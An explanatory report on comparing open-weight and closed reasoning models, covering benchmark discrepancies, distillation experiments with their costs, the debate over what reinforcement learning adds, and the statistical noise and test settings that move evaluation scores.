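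| Benchmark | Preview, December 2024 | Released o3, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 25.2% | about 10% |
| ARC-AGI-1, smaller amount of computation | 75.7% (6 attempts per puzzle) | 41% (low effort) |
| ARC-AGI-1, larger amount of computation | 87.5% (1,024 attempts per puzzle) | 53% (medium effort) |

At its high-effort setting, the released model often timed out or failed to respond. It answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles, and 82% of those answers were right. Its score on the full set could therefore have been anywhere from about 30% to 93%. The foundation left the result off its leaderboard, partly because the quickest answers were also the most accurate.

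OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model from the preview. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), the company had tuned the released model for chat and other products, added the ability to read images, and offered it with less computation than the preview. OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of ARC-AGI's public training puzzles but did not directly train the released model on the benchmark. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI, quoted in Candid.Technology's *OpenAI’s o3 model scores lower than initially promised*, said the changes made the model cheaper to run and more useful in general.

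For FrontierMath, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests three possible reasons for the difference between OpenAI's score and Epoch AI's. OpenAI might have used a more powerful internal harness, more test-time computation, or an earlier set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch AI used 290. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* noted that OpenAI had also published a lower figure in December, which agreed with Epoch AI's. So OpenAI had not concealed the weaker result, but the headlines used the higher one. Neither score is very reliable, because the benchmark was faulty. Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems in June 2026, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

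OpenAI changed the model, its training data and its computation together, so outsiders can't say how much each contributed to the drop. They can work out a little about the preview from the token counts in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). Six attempts at each of the 100 puzzles took 33.5 million tokens, and 1,024 attempts took 5.7 billion. Both come to about 56,000 tokens per attempt, so the extra computation went into more attempts rather than longer ones. The estimated cost rose from $26 per puzzle to $4,560. ARC Prize could only guess what happened within an attempt. It suggested that o3 searched through possible chains of steps while a second model judged them, and it still called its explanations speculative after testing the released model.

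If an open-weight model had scored 53% on these puzzles in March 2025, it would have trailed "o3" by at least 22 points that month and, without changing, matched the medium-effort version in April.

### Scores that customers cannot reproduce

Some published scores come from models running without their usual safeguards. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, running without production safeguards, scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. At launch, the public version refused to write such attacks. Anthropic sells the same underlying model as Fable 5, with full safeguards, and as Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and was at first restricted to selected partners. In two rows of its Astra table, OpenAI printed Mythos scores in the columns for Fable and explained this in a footnote.

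Turning safeguards off is sensible when the aim is to find out how dangerous a model could be. It also makes the comparison with open-weight models closer, since anyone can run those without a developer's classifiers. But a customer choosing between an open and a closed model needs to know how the closed one behaves with its safeguards on. A parity claim in biology or cybersecurity can therefore be true for only one of these purposes.

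A closed model's score may also change after publication. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the Astra post. Claude Fable 5.1's score on the hardest FrontierMath problems fell from 87.8% to 78% within three hours, was back up to 83% the next day, and later returned to 87.8%. OpenAI also raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a test of recent software flaws from 5.5% to 11.5%, then told Forlini that it might reverse the change because the higher figure reflected a reasoning level not on sale. The post now gives 5.5%, but OpenAI attributes the low score in a footnote to a limit on the number of steps, which customers would not face. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which explanation is right. An OpenAI spokesperson said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact version of the model, the harness and the run.

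Laboratories also have models that outsiders cannot test. OpenAI had shown o3 by the time DeepSeek released R1. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a small group of organisations in April 2026, two months before Fable 5 reached the public. OpenAI delayed Astra because of the model's cybersecurity abilities, according to The Next Web (2026). An open-weight model that equals the best public closed model may therefore still be behind its rivals' best model. Open-weight developers may also be holding back stronger models, so public scores don't establish a firm lower limit on the gap.

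### What a black-box comparison can settle

A black-box comparison uses only a system's inputs and outputs. It can establish how well a service performed on a given date, at a given price and setting, which is all many buyers need to know. The foundation's result for Astra is a good example of such a claim. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 at maximum effort with the standard harness, at a cost of $26,098. A rival could try to beat that result without knowing how Astra works. The claim also needs a date because access to a service can change. Anthropic, for example, suspended access to Fable 5 for a time soon after its launch.

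The same comparison can't show which model performs better for its size, because the closed model's size is secret. Price is a poor guide to size. Anthropic charged less than half as much for Mythos 5 as for Mythos Preview, while describing the new model as comparable or somewhat stronger. Mythos 5 might be smaller, the hardware might be cheaper, or Anthropic might have accepted a lower profit margin.

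Matching scores also cannot show that two developers used similar methods, so accusations that a developer copied a closed model need other evidence. Researchers need to know which traces a student model trained on, and what it could do beforehand, to find out how much it can gain from a teacher model's traces.

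## Experiments that distil a stronger model under known conditions

In November 2024, ten weeks after OpenAI announced o1, *O1 Replication Journey* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2024) showed that two rounds of fine-tuning were enough for an open-weight model to match an early version of o1 on a mathematics exam. The group, based mainly at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, started from Qwen2.5-Math-72B, which Alibaba had specialised in mathematics. They first fine-tuned it on competition solutions that GPT-4o-mini had rewritten in a longer form, to accustom it to writing at length. Then they fine-tuned it on tens of thousands of solutions from o1. Because OpenAI hides o1's reasoning traces, the team had to prompt o1 to write out long chains of steps in its visible answers.

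The student solved 13 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024, while o1-preview solved 12 and o1-mini solved 21. On MATH-500 it scored 87.2%, between o1-preview's 85.5% and o1-mini's 90.0%. The paper's subtitle describes the student as "surpassing" o1-preview, though its lead on AIME was only one problem. The results table has no score for Qwen2.5-Math-72B before this training, so it doesn't show how much of the student's performance came from o1.

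Huang and colleagues published the result largely as a warning. They argued that many of the teams then announcing replications of o1 were distilling it without saying so, which made it hard to tell whose methods worked. They also argued that a student model can never surpass its teacher, and that researchers who rely on distillation won't learn to build the search and training methods behind o1. To encourage disclosure, they graded seven replication efforts for transparency on a scale of 100. DeepSeek's R1-Lite, a forerunner of R1, got 20 points and one project got none. These grades measure how much a team disclosed, so a low grade is not evidence that the team copied o1. They gave their own paper 79 and described this as a perfect score, although they say in a footnote that they will not fully disclose their distillation of o1 because of OpenAI's terms of use.

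### One base model, two kinds of training

DeepSeek could run a cleaner experiment because it owned the teacher model, R1. For the paper *DeepSeek-R1*, the company trained two copies of the same base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. It trained one with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science problems, without a teacher, and the other by supervised fine-tuning on the 800,000 examples from R1.

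| Training of the 32B base | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Distillation from R1 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |

The distilled copy scored higher on all four tests than the base model trained with reinforcement learning alone, with a lead of 25.6 points on AIME. Reinforcement learning alone brought the base model only to about the level of QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model Alibaba released in November 2024.

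The teacher was a far larger model that had learned to reason largely through reinforcement learning, and the distilled model benefited from that training without having to repeat it. This result therefore does not show that imitation is the better method in general. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is an economical and effective way to improve a small model, but that advancing "beyond the boundaries of human intelligence" may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning. It did not apply reinforcement learning to the distilled model after fine-tuning, although it expected that doing so would raise the scores substantially.

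### From a thousand examples to a million

Other groups soon ran similar experiments and published their data. In January 2025 the NovaSky team at the University of California, Berkeley, released a model that had cost less than $450 to train. NovaSky's *Sky-T1* describes how the team took answers from QwQ-32B-Preview, discarded those that failed a check against known solutions or test programs, used GPT-4o-mini to tidy the layout, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the resulting 17,000 examples. The team called the model "on par with o1-preview". Sky-T1 scored 43.3% on AIME 2024, above the 40.0% that NovaSky listed for o1-preview but slightly below the 44.6% that OpenAI had published.

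In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained the same base model on only 1,000 examples. They collected 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking answer them all. They removed most of the questions that either of two Qwen models could already solve, and picked examples from 50 subject areas, favouring long reasoning traces. Training took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips and raised the model's AIME score from 26.7% to 50.0%.

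A technique the team calls budget forcing raised the score further, to 56.7%. The software blocks the marker that would end the model's reasoning and adds the word "Wait", after which the model often rechecks its work and corrects a mistake. According to the paper's abstract, s1 beat o1-preview by "up to 27%" on competition mathematics. That figure is relative, and the lead was 12 percentage points, or between three and four problems.

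The choice of examples mattered a good deal. Training on the chosen thousand gave 50.0% on AIME, while training on a thousand picked at random from the same pool gave 36.7%. Training on all 59,000 under the same conditions gave 53.3%, which is not reliably different from 50.0%, and took 394 hours of chip time instead of 7.

Bespoke Labs, a start-up, repeated NovaSky's recipe but took the traces from a better teacher, DeepSeek-R1, and changed a few smaller details. Its model, *Bespoke-Stratos*, scored 63.3% on AIME, 20 points above Sky-T1, according to figures that Muennighoff and colleagues collected.

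Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, set out to reproduce DeepSeek's whole method in three steps: distillation, pure reinforcement learning, and the two combined. Hugging Face's *Open R1* marks the first step as complete in May 2025, when the company released 350,000 verified traces from R1 and a 7-billion-parameter model trained on them. The model scored 52.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 51.3% for DeepSeek's own distilled 7B model in Hugging Face's test. It was also slightly ahead on GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench, but 4.5 points behind on MATH-500.

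OpenThoughts is the most systematic of these projects. In *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2026) ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments, changing one step of the data preparation at a time and training a 7B model on 31,600 examples. They used the results to build a set of 1.2 million examples with QwQ-32B as the teacher.

| Student | Base model | Teacher | Examples | AIME 2024 before | AIME 2024 after |
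|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *O1 Replication Journey* model | Qwen2.5-Math-72B | o1 | tens of thousands | – | 43.3% |
| Sky-T1 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | QwQ-32B-Preview | 17,000 | 16.7% | 43.3% |
| Bespoke-Stratos | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | DeepSeek-R1 | 17,000 | – | 63.3% |
| s1 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1,000 | 26.7% | 50.0% (56.7% with "Wait") |
| OpenR1-Distill | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 350,000 | – | 52.7% |
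| OpenThinker3 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | QwQ-32B | 1.2 million | 15.0% | 69.0% |

The scores are safest to compare within a row. NovaSky and Muennighoff's team tested the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and got AIME scores ten points apart. In a headline result from OpenThoughts, Guha and colleagues report that OpenThinker3 beat DeepSeek's distilled 7B model by 20.5 points on GPQA Diamond. They measured DeepSeek's model at 33.2%, but DeepSeek had reported 49.1% and Hugging Face got between 50% and 53%. Using those higher scores, the lead shrinks to between one and five points. All the students are Qwen models, so any test questions in Qwen's original training data could have inflated every result in the table.

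### What the $450 leaves out

NovaSky's $450 paid for renting eight H100 chips for 19 hours. It excludes the cost of generating the traces and of the experiments that led to the final recipe. At the same rate, the final training run for s1 would have cost about $20, but to find its 1,000 examples the team had Gemini answer about 59,000 questions and Claude 3.5 Sonnet grade the two Qwen models' attempts at them. These are still modest sums for a university. The large costs were for the teacher and the base model, which Alibaba had trained on trillions of tokens.

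In NovaSky's trials, the gains depended heavily on the base model. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters improved only modestly and often repeated themselves. Fine-tuning a 14B model on coding problems raised its LiveCodeBench score from 42.6% to 46.3%. DeepSeek had similar trouble with reinforcement learning. In early runs, a 7B model and a 16B model wrote longer answers without getting better at AIME, and the company saw large gains only with models of 32 billion parameters or more.

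Size is only part of the explanation. OpenThinker3 did very well with 7 billion parameters, though it needed 1.2 million examples. DeepSeek also succeeded with a different 7B model, Qwen2-Math-7B, presumably because Alibaba had already trained it heavily on mathematics.

The 20-point gap between Sky-T1 and Bespoke-Stratos suggests that the teacher matters too, but the highest-scoring model is not always the best teacher. Guha and colleagues found that QwQ-32B, the full release that followed the preview, was a better teacher than R1 despite scoring lower on their target benchmarks. A student can also outperform its teacher on a narrow task, contrary to what Huang and colleagues argued. Hugging Face reported that a 32B model trained on R1's solutions to programming problems beat R1 on a set of olympiad problems.

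The $450 figure is a fair estimate of the extra cost for somebody who just wants a reasoning model, because Qwen and QwQ are free to download. It is little help in estimating the cost of building a model like o1 without a teacher. NovaSky wrote that its result showed one could "replicate high-level reasoning capabilities affordably", which is true only for people who can start from somebody else's reasoning model.

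### Why imitation failed in 2023

These results look surprising beside the earlier study *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), in which Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned open models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70% of the imitators' outputs to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and general academic questions, the imitators closed little or none of the gap between their base models and ChatGPT. They had picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, but their facts were often wrong. Using a stronger base model helped much more than adding imitation data, which barely helped.

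The usual explanation for the change is that later students learned from verified reasoning traces. A trace shows a student how to get from a problem to its solution, including the false starts, whereas a chat answer mostly shows what a good reply looks like. The Sky-T1 and Open R1 teams also discarded traces that reached a wrong answer.

Verifying the answers seems to matter less than the reasoning traces themselves. Muennighoff and colleagues deliberately kept wrong answers in their data because they wanted to capture the reasoning process, and their grader marked only 53.6% of the 1,000 solutions correct. Guha and colleagues tried many ways of checking and filtering answers, and none gave a significant improvement. So a student model can apparently learn useful habits, such as checking a result or trying a second approach, from a solution that reaches a wrong answer.

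The later projects probably also benefited from stronger base models and a narrower target. The Qwen models of 2024 were far stronger than the open models available to Gudibande's group, which had found that the base model mattered most. Gudibande and colleagues had also shown that narrow imitation could work, since a model trained on ChatGPT's answers to one kind of factual question improved on such questions. They doubted that imitation could match ChatGPT broadly, and good scores in contest mathematics do not contradict that.

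### New ability, or better use of the old

Muennighoff and colleagues doubt that 1,000 examples could teach a model to reason. They suggest that Qwen's original training already included plenty of reasoning, and that fine-tuning "just activates" the ability. Researchers have debated the same question at greater length for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains models on problems with checkable answers.

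Much of the argument relies on comparing pass@1 with pass@k for large k. Suppose a base model solves a problem once in 200 attempts, and training raises this to one in two. Pass@1 rises from 0.5% to 50%. But given 1,000 attempts, the base model already had a 99% chance of solving the problem at least once. In that sense, training made the model more reliable at something it could already do.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that current reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to use reasoning that its base model could already produce. Trained models did better when each model had a single attempt at a problem, but the base models overtook them when both had many attempts. Training also often narrowed the range of problems that a model could solve at all. The team measured how likely the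 base model was to write the trained model's solutions, and found that it was already capable of that reasoning. They found that distillation, by contrast, can bring in new patterns of reasoning from the teacher.

On this view, reinforcement learning in DeepSeek's experiment got more out of the abilities one copy of Qwen already had, while distillation from R1 added to the other copy's abilities. This conflicts with the explanation that Muennighoff's team gave for s1, unless a thousand examples mostly activate an ability while hundreds of thousands also add to it. OpenThoughts provides some support for that possibility. Its student models kept improving as the data grew from thousands of examples to over a million, which would be odd if fine-tuning only activated existing abilities.

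Pass@k can overstate a model's ability because a model can be right by luck. An AIME problem has 1,000 possible answers, so a program that guessed at random would have about a 23% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 256 attempts. Pass@k therefore gives some credit to any model that produces varied answers, and base models' answers vary more.

Several replies accept the measurements but dispute what they mean. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through training instead of only the total. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but others that it had solved were no longer solved, and these losses increasingly offset the gains. When training used only problems that the model had failed eight times out of eight, pass@256 rose above the base model's. Training on easier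 problems could lower pass@256.

That result can be consistent with the rule that reinforcement learning needs some successes to reinforce. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) restates the rule and concludes that standard training gets no signal from the problems that would extend a model's range. But a model that fails a problem eight times may still solve it on a later attempt, which would give the algorithm a rare success to reinforce.

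Other papers have tried to establish when each side is right. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that training helps on problems where the model's most common answer is correct, and does harm where the model sometimes answers correctly but a wrong answer is more common. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) compares Yue's result with that of ProRL, a study in which longer training kept the trained model ahead at large k. It proves that both outcomes are possible. The base model must overtake the trained model if training eliminates rare successes on the hardest problems, but otherwise it need not. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes a similar compromise as the current consensus, which is that reinforcement learning sharpens what a model can already do and may produce new behaviour near the edge of its competence.

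The most informative recent experiment is in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a copy of Qwen3-4B-Base by reinforcement learning, then ran both models on 120 AIME problems. The base model wrote each answer, but wherever the two models rated different next tokens most likely, which happened at about 4% of positions, the researchers inserted the trained model's choice.

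| | Pass@1 | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | – |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| Base model with about 4% of tokens borrowed | 18.4% | 90.5% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 100% |

A model that wrote 96% of each answer itself got nearly all of the benefit of the training. More than a third of the benefit came from the trained model's usual first word, "Alright". Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work that traces this opening to Qwen3's training data, which suggests that the base model had already been trained on reasoning traces that start this way.

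The training taught the model more than a few verbal habits. In a sample of successful answers, three-quarters of the borrowed tokens that changed the text were ordinary content words. When the researchers used fixed rules to insert "Wait" into the base model's answers, accuracy fell by more than half. In s1, the same word had helped a model that could already use it. The trained model also processed the whole answer so far at every step to supply the borrowed 4%, and each borrowed token changed everything the base model wrote afterwards. The combined system's answers were nearly twice as long as the base model's.

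Zhang and colleagues also repeated Yue's test. With 256 attempts per problem, the trained model no longer led, solving 61.4% of problems to the base model's 61.6%. The combined system solved 67.5%, significantly more than the trained model, though its lead over the base model was less certain. The trained model's choices therefore had some value that its pass@256 score did not reflect. The researchers say this doesn't prove that reinforcement learning creates solutions the base model could not have found, because their system is a hybrid and even 256 attempts do not show everything a model can do.

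*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) similarly found that reinforcement learning changed which answers models gave without reshaping how they represent arithmetic errors internally. But an older result counts against the idea that models merely replay traces from their original training. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, before o1 was released. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. The ability may already have been latent in the base model, but it cannot have come from the outputs of o1 or its imitators.

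Yue's group seems to be right about much of the standard training that open developers used in 2025, but not about reinforcement learning in general. Whether training adds new abilities or mostly draws out those the base model already has matters more for predicting which developers can keep up than for someone who asks a question once. If it mostly draws them out, a developer with a weak base model can't compensate with clever training. Someone who can't check hundreds of answers benefits either way when a model's rare successes become frequent.

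### How far the gains reach

The student models did best on the kinds of problem they had trained on. Sky-T1 roughly matched o1-preview in mathematics and on the harder programming problems, but trailed it by 18 points (56.8% to 75.2%) on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. s1 beat o1-preview on AIME, a mathematics contest, but was nearly 14 points behind it on GPQA Diamond.

Adding training data in a second subject can also lower a model's score in the first. NovaSky initially trained its model on a few thousand mathematics problems, and it scored 43.3% on AIME. When the team added coding examples, the score fell to 36.7%, and they had to add harder problems in both subjects to restore it.

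Within a subject, the gains carry over to new questions. Guha and colleagues set four benchmarks aside until they had chosen their training recipe. OpenThinker3, trained on 1.2 million worked solutions, improved greatly on three of them, for example from 2.0% to 42.7% on a university-run mathematics contest from February 2025. On the fourth, the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which demand expert knowledge, it scored 10.2%, slightly below its base model's 12.7%.

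Huang and colleagues went furthest in testing abilities beyond exams. They fine-tuned a general model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, on 10,750 examples in English and Chinese derived from o1's mathematical solutions, then tested it outside mathematics. Three experts gave its answers to general requests higher marks than the original model's, with the average rising from 81.6 to 88.0 on one set and from 77.2 to 87.2 on another. The model also became slightly better at resisting false premises in a question. But its accuracy fell on all three tests of factual knowledge, by as much as 6.4 points, partly because its answers included fake web searches with made-up results. On one of three safety tests, its score dropped from 92.0% to 86.5%. Apart from the mathematics, these results are close to what Gudibande's group had found a year and a half earlier, when raters liked the answers more but factual accuracy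 did not improve.

By early 2025, a small team with a strong open base model and a good teacher could match o1-preview on contest mathematics for a few hundred dollars in computing. The evidence for a broader claim is thin. The evaluations of Sky-T1, s1, OpenR1-Distill and OpenThinker3 used exam questions and programming puzzles, which don't require a model to work for hours with tools or recover from its mistakes in someone else's codebase.

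## Repeating the measurements: noise, settings and serving

Several parity claims from 2024 and 2025 depended on one or two exam problems. On AIME 2024, the model that Huang's group distilled from o1 beat o1-preview by one problem, and DeepSeek-R1's 0.6-point lead over o1 was equivalent to less than a fifth of a problem. Whether such leads mean anything depends on how much a score varies when the model stays the same.

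### The error in a 30-problem exam

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes two sources of variation in a model's score, prediction noise and data noise. Prediction noise arises because a model answers the same question differently on different attempts. Data noise arises because the examiners could have set 30 other problems of the same kind, on which the model might have scored higher or lower.

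Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that covers both. If a model attempts each of n problems once and gets a share s of them right, the standard error of its score is √(s(1 − s)/n). For a score of 80% on AIME's 30 problems, that is √(0.8 × 0.2/30), or 7.3 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, so this score is compatible with a true ability anywhere from 66% to 94%.

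DeepSeek gave R1 64 attempts per problem, but extra attempts reduce only part of the error. With K attempts at each of n problems, the standard error is √((V + W/K)/n), where V measures how much the model's chance of success differs between problems and W measures how much its results vary between attempts at the same problem. Raising K shrinks only the W/K term. Suppose R1 always solved 24 of the 30 problems and never solved the other six. W would be zero, and the error would stay at 7.3 points regardless of the number of attempts. If R1 instead had an 80% chance of solving each problem, V would be zero, and 64 attempts would reduce the error to 0.9 points.

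Real models lie between these extremes. *Evaluation is All You Need* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports 64 runs of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on AIME 2024. The average was 71.8%, but single runs ranged from 60.0% to 83.3%, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points. In seven runs, the model scored below the 63.6% that DeepSeek listed for o1-mini, although its average was higher. Averaging all 64 runs reduces this noise to 0.7 points. Miller's formula gives a total error of 8.2 points for a single run. Since the two kinds of noise add as squares, the choice of problems contributes about 6 points, which rerunning cannot reduce.

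Data noise matters here because a claim about mathematical ability has to hold for problems beyond the 30 in AIME 2024. It doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know which model did better on those 30. Wang accepts ignoring it in a few cases, such as famous open problems, where the particular question is the point, but the AIME 2024 problems have already been solved. The formula may even understate the noise here. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that error bars of this kind are usually much too small for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions.

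### Comparing two models on the same problems

If two models with scores near 80% had taken different exams, the standard error of the difference between them would be √(SE_A² + SE_B²), or 10.3 points, and one would need to lead by about 20 points for the result to be significant. Two models that take the same exam can be compared more tightly, because an unusually hard set of problems lowers both scores. The paired formula subtracts this shared part:

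SE of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

Here r is the correlation between the two models' results on each problem. If r is 0.5, the error falls to 7.3 points and the required lead to about 14. An r of 0.5 is realistic. Wang compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that, on many benchmarks, the paired error is about the same as the error in one model's score, which is what a correlation of 0.5 produces. Combining pairing with repeated attempts reduces the error further. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang puts the smallest detectable difference between two typical models at 11 points with neither method, 8 with pairing alone, and 2 to 4 with both.

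By Wang's rule of thumb, a model with R1's scores would have to lead or trail a rival by about 14 points on AIME 2024, 6 on GPQA Diamond, 4 on SWE-bench Verified or 1.4 on MATH-500 for the difference to be statistically significant. None of R1's differences from o1 on those four tests was that large. This only weakly supports parity. The AIME result is consistent with anything from R1 being 14 points worse to its being 15 points better, and shorter exams are more likely to show no significant difference. DeepSeek could not have done the paired calculation, which requires both models' results on each problem, because it had copied only o1's totals.

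A test can also measure less than its number of problems suggests when those problems share a source. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, studied this in benchmarks such as GSM-Symbolic, which contains many variants of the same school mathematics questions. When Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 templates, a small Qwen model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points between draws, but with ten variants of each of ten templates it was 9.2. The effect is milder on SWE-bench Verified, which takes its 500 tasks from only 12 software projects. Scores varied by 7.1 points on 40 tasks drawn at random and by 9.0 points on 40 tasks from two projects.

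### Rerunning the small reasoning models

By early 2025 several groups had announced that further reinforcement learning improved DeepSeek's small distilled models. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested whether the improvements held up when the evaluations were repeated.

They first measured the noise by running nine open-weight models, six with 1.5 billion parameters and three with 7 billion, on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and AMC 2023, an easier contest with 40 problems. Each model took each test 20 times with different seeds, the numbers that determine a model's random choices as it writes. They reported a standard deviation between runs of 5 to 15 points. The upper figure seems too high, since no standard deviation in their main results table exceeds nine points, but even five points is one and a half AIME problems. They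 recommend averaging at least ten runs on small tests. The developers of two models in their survey, LIMO and Oat-Zero, had reported AIME scores from one attempt per problem.

Then they changed the settings. Temperature controls how often a model picks a less likely next word, and varying it from 0 to 1 moved scores by up to 15 points. Higher temperatures tended to improve accuracy but make results less stable. Changing top-p, which excludes the least likely words, moved scores by up to 8 points. A low limit on answer length cut some answers off before the model had finished. Instruction-tuned models also did worse without their chat template, the standard layout for questions that they were trained on.

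Hardware also made a difference. On AIME 2024, the same model's score varied by up to 8 points across five computing clusters. Some of that variation is probably noise that remained after averaging. If each score averaged ten runs, as in most of these tests, chance alone would spread the five scores over roughly four points.

Finally, the team retested the published models on identical rented machines, using each model's best settings. They averaged ten runs on AIME and three on MATH-500. The number after ± is the standard deviation between runs.

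| Model | Further training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | none | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 | 84.9 ± 0.3 |
| Open-RS1 | reinforcement learning | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 | 85.1 ± 0.8 |
| II-Thought | reinforcement learning | 32.0 ± 5.9 | 24.0 ± 4.1 | 86.6 ± 0.6 |
| FastCuRL | reinforcement learning | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 | 87.9 ± 1.2 |
| DeepScaleR | reinforcement learning | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 | 87.8 ± 1.0 |
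| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | none | 12.3 ± 3.2 | 7.3 ± 3.4 | 77.1 ± 1.2 |
| s1.1 | supervised fine-tuning | 19.0 ± 3.2 | 21.0 ± 5.5 | 80.8 ± 0.6 |
| Bespoke-Stratos | supervised fine-tuning | 20.3 ± 4.3 | 18.0 ± 4.8 | 84.7 ± 0.5 |
| OpenThinker | supervised fine-tuning | 30.5 ± 6.2 | 26.0 ± 4.4 | 88.3 ± 1.4 |

The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15% on several tests, but these disappeared when the measurements were repeated. Among the models built by further reinforcement learning on R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, only DeepScaleR improved significantly across the benchmarks. II-Thought and FastCuRL improved on AIME 2024, but Hochlehnert and colleagues judged that the gains did not carry over significantly to the 2025 exam, and concluded that the training had overfitted to existing tests. Supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces did better, with clear gains on both exams.

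The verdict on FastCuRL looks a little harsh. An average of ten runs varies about a third as much as a single run, so overlapping ± ranges do not show that a gain is noise. FastCuRL gained 4.7 points on AIME 2025, slightly more than twice the standard error from prediction noise. Open-RS1's gain of 0.2 points on AIME 2024 is negligible by any method.

The comparison between the two kinds of training is also uneven. The models in the bottom half of the table started at 12.3% on AIME 2024 and were then trained on R1's traces, while those in the top half started from a model that had already been trained on such traces. The results show that most early-2025 reinforcement learning recipes added little to a small distilled model, but reinforcement learning often produced significant gains in models that had not been distilled. For example, Oat-Zero raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 from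 64.3% to 79.4%, though Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version scored 82.9%.

### Small changes to the test

Sun and colleagues measured how conditions that developers rarely mention affect scores. They tested 20 open-weight models, including DeepSeek's distilled models, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and TinyR1, which Sun had helped to build. They averaged 64 attempts per problem and changed one condition at a time. The table gives the changes in score, in percentage points.

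| What changed | Benchmark | R1-Distill 1.5B | R1-Distill 14B | R1-Distill 32B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (repeat of the test) | AIME 2024 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Copy of the exam | AIME 2024 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| Copy of the exam | AIME 2025 | 1.2 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| Instruction before or after the problem | AIME 2025 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Model split across two chips | AIME 2024 | 1.5 | 0.8 | – | – |
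| Lettering of the options | GPQA Diamond | 9.5 | 9.4 | 7.3 | 11.9 |
| Position of the right answer | GPQA Diamond | 8.6 | 3.2 | 6.1 | 3.4 |

Some AIME problems come with a diagram. Some copies of AIME include the code that draws it and others leave it out, and models mostly did better when they had the code.

Some evaluation software always lists the right answer to a multiple-choice question first, as option A. When Sun and colleagues used that layout as their baseline, DeepSeek's distilled models scored 2.2 to 6.5 points higher on GPQA Diamond than DeepSeek had reported. Moving the right answer to another position generally lowered the scores. A tester who overlooked this default could inflate a model's score by more than the 4.2 points that separated R1 from o1 on the same benchmark.

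Fixing the seed can mislead too. It makes a model repeat much the same answers, so averaging more runs no longer evens out the effect of a lucky or unlucky seed. Sun and colleagues ran each model 16 times on each of 16 fixed seeds. On AIME 2024, the 14B model's average ranged from 58.1% to 76.2% across seeds, and the 32B model's from 66.7% to 75.0%. A developer who picked the 14B model's best seed could truthfully report a 16-run average higher than the 32B model's on any seed tested.

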